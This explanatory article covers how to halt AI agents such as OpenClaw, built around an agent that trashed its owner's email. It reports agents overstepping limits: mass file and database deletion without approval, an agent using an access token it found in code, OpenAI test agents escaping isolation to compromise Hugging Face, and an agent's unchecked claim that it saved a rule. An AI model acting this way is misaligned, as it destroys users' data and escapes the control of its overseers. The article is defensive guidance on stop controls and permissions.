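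The passenger alarm on a train is an even closer comparison. On current trains, pulling it between stations alerts the driver, who decides where to stop, rather than applying the brakes. Similarly, whether OpenClaw stops after an ordinary chat message depends on its model's output. In 2013, smoke filled a carriage at Holland Park station on the London Underground, and the passengers pulled the alarm. About thirteen of them eventually climbed out onto the track. According to Perez, investigators found that fear had spread because the passengers "perceived little or no response". Yue's screenshot also shows no response to her orders, and she ran to the computer.

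An agent can also be too easy to stop. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger changed their display name to match the owner's. This is a good reason to have the gateway, rather than the model, check who sent a stop command.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez lists six places where someone could halt a running agent. The list isn't complete, and the order is not a recommended sequence.

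| Place | What a halt there does | What it leaves | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Ends further output | Instructions already issued may still go ahead | Model provider |
| Connections to tools and services | Cuts off a tool | The program may retry or find another route | Deployer (whoever puts the agent to use) |
| The computer running the agent program | Shuts the program down | Someone can start it again elsewhere | Deployer or cloud operator |
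| The servers running the model | Stops the model from answering | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued | Model provider |
| The processors under those servers | Withholds computing power | Existing export controls cover buying chips, not running them | Chip maker or regulator |
| The power supply | Cuts the electricity | Logs may be damaged, and outside effects remain | Utility or data centre |

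Someone who runs OpenClaw at home is the deployer, owns the computer, and can unplug it. Yue therefore had more control than a company that rents an agent from a cloud provider, but she had to reach the Mac mini before she could use or unplug it.

The service an agent is acting on can also stop it, though the table leaves this out. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another broke out of a test environment, and 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In Yue's case, the equivalent would have been Gmail refusing the agent's requests. That is harder to arrange because she had given the agent access, and Gmail can't easily distinguish a mistaken clean-up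 from one the user wants.

### Faster than a person can react

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, but its figures appear in TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. All the coverage appears to rely on the developer's own account.

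According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer wanted a test copy of the project so that the agent could try out fixes without touching the working files. The copy contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that in this case pointed to the working files. While cleaning up, the agent followed the junctions and deleted the files they pointed to. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same cause. The agent deleted about 55,550 files, of which it was supposed to delete only about 7,300.

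The average speed was 48,218 ÷ 103, or about 468 working files per second. The table uses this average as if the speed were constant. It also includes the invented email loop from the earlier examples for comparison, which moves four emails per second.

| Time from the first deletion until a stop takes effect | Working files lost | Emails moved by the invented loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 470 | 4 |
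| 10 seconds | 4,700 | 40 |
| 1 minute | 28,100 | 240 |
| 3 minutes | 48,218 (all of them) | 720 |

The deletion took 103 seconds. Stopping it after ten seconds would have saved about nine-tenths of the files, but that is quick for a person, who has to be looking at the screen, understand what is happening, and press the right key. Stopping it after three minutes, roughly the time between Yue's first question and her last order, would have saved none.

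A stop that depends on a person noticing the problem can therefore work only if they notice before the damage is done. Yue had a chance because her agent's commands were appearing in her chat and the deletions went on for minutes. The developer apparently found out only when the agent reported afterwards that it had broken something, so even a stop button that always worked would not have helped.

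In some cases an agent acts too quickly for even someone watching to stop it. According to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, an agent in the coding program Cursor deleted the main database and backups of PocketOS, a software company, in nine seconds with a single request to the company's hosting provider. Tom's Guide's *'I guessed instead of verifying'* reports that the agent had run into mismatched credentials in a test environment and used an access token it found in the code. Stopping the agent after the provider had accepted the request would probably have made no difference.

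In theory, slow commands give people more time to stop them. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on Google's developer forum, Saw_Moe quotes an agent's admission that a delete command running for more than 16 minutes had erased a web application's source code. This is an anecdote, and the explanation is the agent's own. The command may also have deleted the files in the first few seconds and then got stuck.

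An automatic limit on deletions can pause an agent even when nobody has noticed a problem. The Claude Code agent was supposed to delete about 7,300 files. If the program had allowed that many deletions and then asked for approval, it would have paused after about 14 seconds, having deleted at most 7,300 working files. But it is hard to choose the right limit in advance. A limit of 50 emails would have interrupted Yue's agent early, but it would also interrupt every large clean-up a user wants.

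Perez suggests making some actions reversible for a while, for example by keeping deleted items recoverable, and storing important records where the agent cannot reach them. Gmail already keeps deleted email recoverable in its trash. The developer and PocketOS had less protection because their agents could also reach the backup copies. According to InternetUA, Claude Code's deletion also destroyed the earlier file versions stored in the project's Git repository.

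### Stop controls that did not respond

Two reports about Google Antigravity, a program in which agents write and run code, resemble Yue's experience more closely. Both are anecdotes that individual users posted on Google's forum, and neither includes logs that would establish the cause.

One user, Ihza_Fikri_Zaki_Karu, in *[Antigravity IDE / Agent Execution] Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*, could not find a working stop button while Antigravity's agent was running a command. When the user typed a request to stop, Antigravity held the message and displayed "Executor has not processed the previous input yet". A reply recommended closing the application to kill its processes, or waiting for a time limit to expire. Yue also had to kill processes, but Antigravity at least displayed a notice that the message was waiting.

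The anonymous report *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes* describes "Stop Task" and "Cancel Task" buttons in Antigravity that had no visible effect on a Mac. The user had to end the leftover processes by hand in Activity Monitor, the Mac's list of running programs. This happened with three different models, which suggests that the fault was in Antigravity. The commands had apparently already finished, so the leftover processes slowed the computer but were not deleting anything.

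Neither report shows how common such failures are, because people rarely post on a forum when a stop button works. Both are consistent with the July tests of agent frameworks, in which work continued after a cancellation. Both users were apparently at their computers, so they could kill the processes without first having to get to the machine.

### Would the law require a stop button?

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to let a human overseer interrupt the system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state, and these requirements do not apply yet. When they do, no public authority will be able to use the stop procedure itself.

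Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding provisions on stopping AI in only seven. Only three of those, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, are about stopping a system in operation. The survey doesn't discuss personal email agents, but in most cases the scope of each law makes it fairly clear whether it would apply to them.

| Law | When its stopping provisions apply | Would they cover a personal email agent? |
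|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mainly to high-risk systems | No, for ordinary personal use |
| California, AI Transparency Act | A licensee disables the labelling of AI-made content | No |
| China, generative AI measures (2023) | A service produces illegal content or its provider breaks the rules | Not for deleting email |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | A human-like service poses a major security threat or its provider breaks the rules | Very unlikely |
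| South Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | People's lives or bodies are in imminent danger | Not for deleting email |
| South Korea, Framework Act on AI | An investigation finds that a company has broken the law | Unlikely |
| Vietnam, Law on AI | A serious incident occurs | Possibly, if the loss were serious enough |

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes AI used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, and safety components of some products. Tidying an inbox is not on the list, so it would not normally be a high-risk use, even if Yue's mail was professional. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes from the duties of deployers.

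That could change if a company used OpenClaw to screen emailed job applications. Under the Act, someone who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the duties of its provider. The company could then be responsible for the stop function, even though other people wrote the program.

No AI-specific law in the United States gives anyone the power to halt a running system. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to be able to shut their systems down. It would apply only above certain thresholds for computing power and revenue, so it might cover the company that supplies an agent's model, but probably not a free program like OpenClaw.

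A legal duty to provide a stop function might not have helped Yue. In February, OpenClaw already had `/stop` and six stop words, which arguably could have counted as "a similar procedure". It would have been harder to argue that the system came to a halt in a safe state, because a background command could keep deleting email for up to half an hour.

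## Ways to halt a home-run agent from a distance

Someone in Yue's position today should first send `/stop` as a message by itself. If mail keeps disappearing, they should then use a phone browser to remove the agent's access to the Google account. Most of the other methods work only if the user set them up before leaving home.

| Method | What it ends | Needed beforehand | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
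| `/stop` or a listed phrase | The run and most of its shell commands | Nothing | The gateway has to respond and recognise the wording |
| `interrupt` queue mode | The run | A changed setting | Every message ends the run, even "thanks" |
| Buttons on the control page | The run or a chosen task | Remote access to the page | Useless if the gateway hangs |
| Remote shell | The gateway and its runs | Remote login, tested from outside | A gateway killed the wrong way restarts |
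| Revoking Google access | Use of the mailbox | Nothing | The agent keeps running |
| Cutting the power | Everything on the computer | A smart plug, or someone at home | Work may resume when the power returns |
| Cutting the internet | Contact with the model, Gmail and the chat | A router with a phone app | Local commands continue |

### Stopping the agent through OpenClaw

`/stop` is the quickest option, and according to OpenClaw's *Exec tool*, it now ends most background commands too. OpenClaw does not resume an explicitly stopped run, even if the gateway later restarts. But `/stop` applies to only one session, so sending it in the wrong conversation may not halt deletions started by a scheduled job or another chat.

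A user who might forget the command can set the queue mode to `interrupt` for WhatsApp alone. This might not stop a deletion loop running in the background, because the manual mentions only the Stop button and a typed `/stop` as ways to cancel such commands.

Buttons avoid the problem of wording. In release 2026.7.1, from July, OpenClaw (2026) added a Tasks page to its browser control page, where an authorised user can see active and recent background work and cancel queued or running tasks. The same release made the control page show runs that began in a chat app, so a clean-up ordered over WhatsApp should be visible there while it runs.

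By default, though, only the home computer can open the control page. To open it from a phone elsewhere, the user needs a private network or an encrypted tunnel between the phone and the computer. Putting the page on the open internet would be simpler but dangerous, since badly configured pages have already leaked people's keys to strangers. The July release also made it easier to pair OpenClaw's iPhone and Android apps with the gateway by scanning a QR code, but the phone still needs a way to reach the gateway from outside the home.

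### Shutting down the gateway through a remote shell

A remote shell lets the user type commands on the home computer from a phone. On a Mac, the user has to turn on Remote Login, install a terminal app on the phone and, in most homes, set up a private network so that the phone can connect to the computer.

The command to use is `openclaw gateway stop`. According to OpenClaw's *Manage the Gateway service*, the gateway gives active work a grace period, then cancels any remaining runs and waits for their commands to end. It does not schedule the interrupted work to resume.

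A phone shortcut that sends this command could fail when it is needed. Such shortcuts usually open a non-interactive shell, where OpenClaw rejects the command unless it includes `--force`. Someone who had tested the command only by typing it in a terminal window would not have seen it fail.

OpenClaw limits the grace period to 5 seconds when macOS manages the gateway and to 315 seconds when Linux does. The invented email loop from the earlier examples moves four emails per second, so it could move another 20 during the grace period on a Mac. On Linux it could move 1,260, which is more than the 1,200 in the whole example. A Linux user should send `/stop` first so that there is no active run to wait for.

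Killing the gateway's process directly is faster, but OpenClaw can treat this as a crash. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway on macOS*, the Mac app restarts a crashed gateway after one second, then after two, four and eight seconds if it keeps crashing. The new gateway may prompt the agent to continue the interrupted task. `gateway stop` keeps the gateway off, but on a Mac it can come back at the next reboot unless the user added `--disable`.

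Linux users also have to check for "durable" commands, which the model can now start. Linux runs these separately from the gateway, so they survive a gateway restart. A deletion loop started this way needs its own kill command. OpenClaw does not offer durable commands on a Mac.

### Revoking access to the Google account

A user can protect the mailbox without reaching the home computer by revoking the agent's access from a phone. In the Google Account settings, the user finds the list of connected apps and services and deletes the connection that the agent's mail program uses. Later requests with that credential should fail, including those from a background loop that `/stop` missed.

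Google warns developers that a revocation may take some time to have full effect, but does not say how long. At four emails per second, the agent would delete another 240 emails for each minute of delay.

The user also has to revoke the credential the agent is using. Some mail programs sign in with an app password, which the user has to delete separately. If the agent works through a browser that is signed in to Gmail, the user has to sign that browser out. Yue's agent was reportedly working in several of her accounts, so she would have had to revoke its access to each one.

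Sending `/stop` before revoking access is better, because an agent that is still running may respond to the resulting error by looking for another way in, as the agent that deleted PocketOS's database did. Revoking access protects only the Google account, so an agent that is deleting local files will carry on.

### Cutting the power or the internet

Cutting the power ends every process on the computer. The owner can do this from a phone if the computer is on a smart plug, or can ask a neighbour with a key to do it. But a sudden loss of power can damage files that the computer was writing.

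When the power returns, the gateway may resume the interrupted task. On a Mac, the gateway's background service belongs to one user account and starts when that user logs in, so the owner has some time to act if the computer stops at the login screen. It is safer to leave the power off until the owner has revoked the agent's Google access.

Many home routers have an app that can block one device's internet access. The agent then can't reach the mailbox or, in most setups, its model. A script that retries failed requests will continue when the connection returns. The block also cuts off the user's chat and remote shell, so it is best tried after the other methods. Switching off the whole router may also stop the smart plug from responding.

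### Getting trashed mail back

Gmail keeps messages in the trash for 30 days before erasing them. During that time, the user can move them back to the inbox from a phone or any browser. Gmail does not erase archived messages after a set period. If an employer runs the account, an administrator can usually restore erased mail for another 25 days.

Yue therefore had about a month to recover the email her agent had trashed, unless the trash was emptied first. An agent with full access to a mailbox can also delete messages permanently without moving them to the trash. If it does, someone who stops it a minute late could lose email that no setting can restore.

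Recovery is easier if the user has the agent add a label, such as "agent-removed", to each message before archiving or trashing it. One search then finds all of those messages and leaves out any the user deleted by hand.

### Trying the stop on harmless work

Yue tested her agent on a toy inbox for weeks, but her posts quoted in the press don't mention testing whether she could stop it. Such a test takes about ten minutes. The user asks the agent to run a command that writes the time to a text file once a second for five minutes, then sends `/stop` from a phone while it runs. The last line in the file shows when the command ended, regardless of what appears in the chat.

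Stopping the command once after about five seconds and once after a minute is a useful test, because OpenClaw moves commands to the background after ten seconds. In a third attempt, the user could type whatever words come naturally in a panic. If the file keeps growing, the user will have learned, without any real harm, what an unrecognised order looks like on the phone.

The remote methods also need testing, with the phone on mobile data, because home Wi-Fi can hide a fault in the remote connection. To measure how quickly Google's revocation takes effect, the user can run a script that repeatedly stars and unstars one message in a spare account, revoke the script's access, and note when its requests begin to fail.

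A successful test applies only to the version and settings tested. OpenClaw has changed what `/stop` does at least once since February, so the test is worth repeating after an update. A test also can't show whether the model will start its next real command as an independent service, which `/stop` leaves running.

### Approvals that the program enforces

Only the model could carry out Yue's instruction to wait for her approval. OpenClaw can enforce a similar rule itself by holding a shell command until the user answers a prompt. The command then waits even if compaction has removed the instruction.

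This feature already existed when her agent deleted her mail. The 21 February edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) explains how to forward the prompts to a chat app and answer them with `/approve`. The user could allow a command once, always allow it, or deny it, and OpenClaw treated an unanswered prompt as a refusal once it timed out. For someone away from the computer, this is much better than having to stop the agent, because the mail stays where it is if they do nothing.

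But the user had to switch approvals on, because commands outside a sandbox ran without approval by default, according to the February edition of OpenClaw's *Exec Tool*. An undated later edition is stricter, allowing listed programs and prompting for anything else. OpenClaw had dropped this restriction by mid-April, when its *Exec approvals* described running commands without approval as "now the default host behavior". The current edition of *Exec approvals* gives the same default.

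OpenClaw has changed several other behaviours that affect a late stop:

| Behaviour | February 2026 | Current manual |
|---|---|---|
| Shell commands outside a sandbox | Run without asking | Run without asking |
| Ordinary message during a run | Probably waits for the run to end | Reaches the model at the next gap |
| `/stop` and a command that moved to the background | The command continues | The command ends |
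| Quitting the Mac app | The gateway keeps running | On a new setup, the gateway stops too |
| "Always allow" | Covers the whole program | Covers the same command in the same folder |

The change in the last row closes a serious gap. In February, tapping "Always allow" for a harmless inbox search added the mail program to the list, so the program could then trash messages without another prompt. Now a command with different arguments triggers a new prompt.

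A user who wants prompts today can set `tools.exec.mode` to `ask`. They can also permit a program only with certain arguments, for example by letting a mail program search but not delete. The restriction fails if the allowlist also contains an older, unrestricted entry for the same program, because OpenClaw falls back on that entry.

Approvals apply to commands, and one command can loop through a whole inbox. Approvals also wouldn't stop an agent from deleting mail by clicking in a signed-in browser.

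### Narrower access and smaller batches

Google offers several levels of access to Gmail. With read-only access, a program can search and read messages but not change them. The next level useful for a clean-up, `gmail.modify`, lets a program archive and trash messages but not permanently delete them, which requires full access. No level allows archiving without also allowing trashing.

Yue had asked her agent only to suggest what it would archive or delete, and read-only access is enough for that. Such access would have protected her inbox better than any stop function, because the agent couldn't have moved a single email even if it had lost the instruction and ignored every message.

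*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) recommends running OpenClaw under a standard user account, without administrator rights. This limits the damage OpenClaw can do to files on the computer, but it would have done little for Yue, because a Gmail credential works from any user account. The paper also recommends making a backup and requiring confirmation before risky actions. In one example similar to Yue's case, a user asks the agent to "organize" old email, and it deletes many messages before the user notices.

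When an agent deletes mail in batches, the batch size limits how many emails it can wrongly delete between two checks. With a limit of 50, a clean-up of 1,200 emails needs 24 approvals. With a limit of 200 it needs six, but the agent can wrongly delete four times as many emails after one mistaken approval. Increasing the batch size after each approval is a reasonable compromise. If the first batch covers 20 emails, the second 200 and the third the remaining 980, the user approves three times, and a misunderstanding about which newsletters to delete will usually show up among the first 20.

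The limit has to be part of the program that contacts Gmail, since OpenClaw does not count emails. A short script could refuse more than 50 messages per call. But OpenClaw's agent can rewrite the script, even with its file-editing tools turned off, because a shell command can edit files too. The script and the credential therefore need to be stored where the agent's user account cannot read or change them, such as behind the kind of external gate described earlier.

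### Whether prevention makes the stop button secondary

For the task Yue had set, a stop button would matter much less if the agent couldn't delete anything without permission. Read-only access would have prevented the whole incident without anyone having to notice a problem, choose the right word or run to a computer.

The argument is weaker for approvals, because they depend on a person's attention. If each of the sixty commands in the earlier clean-up example triggered a prompt, the user would get one every ten seconds for ten minutes. By the twentieth, many people would be tapping "allow" without reading the prompts, or would have turned them off.

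OpenClaw's choices suggest that its developers expect this. OpenClaw's blog post *Safer Than YOLO* describes asking a person first as "noisy for busy agents" and introduces an optional `auto` mode, in which a second model reviews commands that are not on the list and passes doubtful ones to the user. OpenClaw's *Permission modes* recommends `auto` for coding agents, but by default OpenClaw still asks nobody.

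`auto` would reduce prompts, but it might not have enforced Yue's rule. The blog post says the reviewer receives the command and some technical details about where it will run. It doesn't list the conversation, so the reviewer probably would not have received her instruction to wait. It might still have sent the "nuclear option" command to her for approval, because trashing everything in an inbox looks risky even without context. By default, the reviewer is also the same model as the agent, so both may misjudge a command in the same way.

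Permissions also tend to be wider than the task requires. Zheng and colleagues point out that many users lack the knowledge to set up narrow ones. Narrow permissions also limit what the agent can do, so someone who wants a clean-up next week has a reason to grant full access today and never reduce it.

So prevention should come first, but users still need a way to stop the agent. A user who wants newsletters deleted has to let the agent delete mail, and it may then choose the wrong messages. At that point, only a stop limits the loss. Deleting in small batches and keeping mail in the trash for 30 days make it less important that the stop works within seconds.

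### The agent's promise to remember

Yue's agent told her afterwards that it had saved a rule about approval to its memory. If it did, the rule is an improvement on her original instruction, because a permanent file survives compaction.

The rule is still only text that the model may or may not follow. OpenClaw agents often overrode written restrictions in the benchmark by Li, Feng and Sun, and Yue's earlier edits to her agent's instruction files had not stopped it from acting without permission.

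The agent can also edit its own memory, and a later clean-up of old notes could remove the rule. The agent's promise doesn't show that it saved the rule, so the user has to open the memory file and check.

A model that follows the rule still has to recognise when the rule applies, and it might treat "tidy up my inbox" as approval for everything it does next. With a read-only credential, Gmail would reject the deletion however the model interpreted the request.
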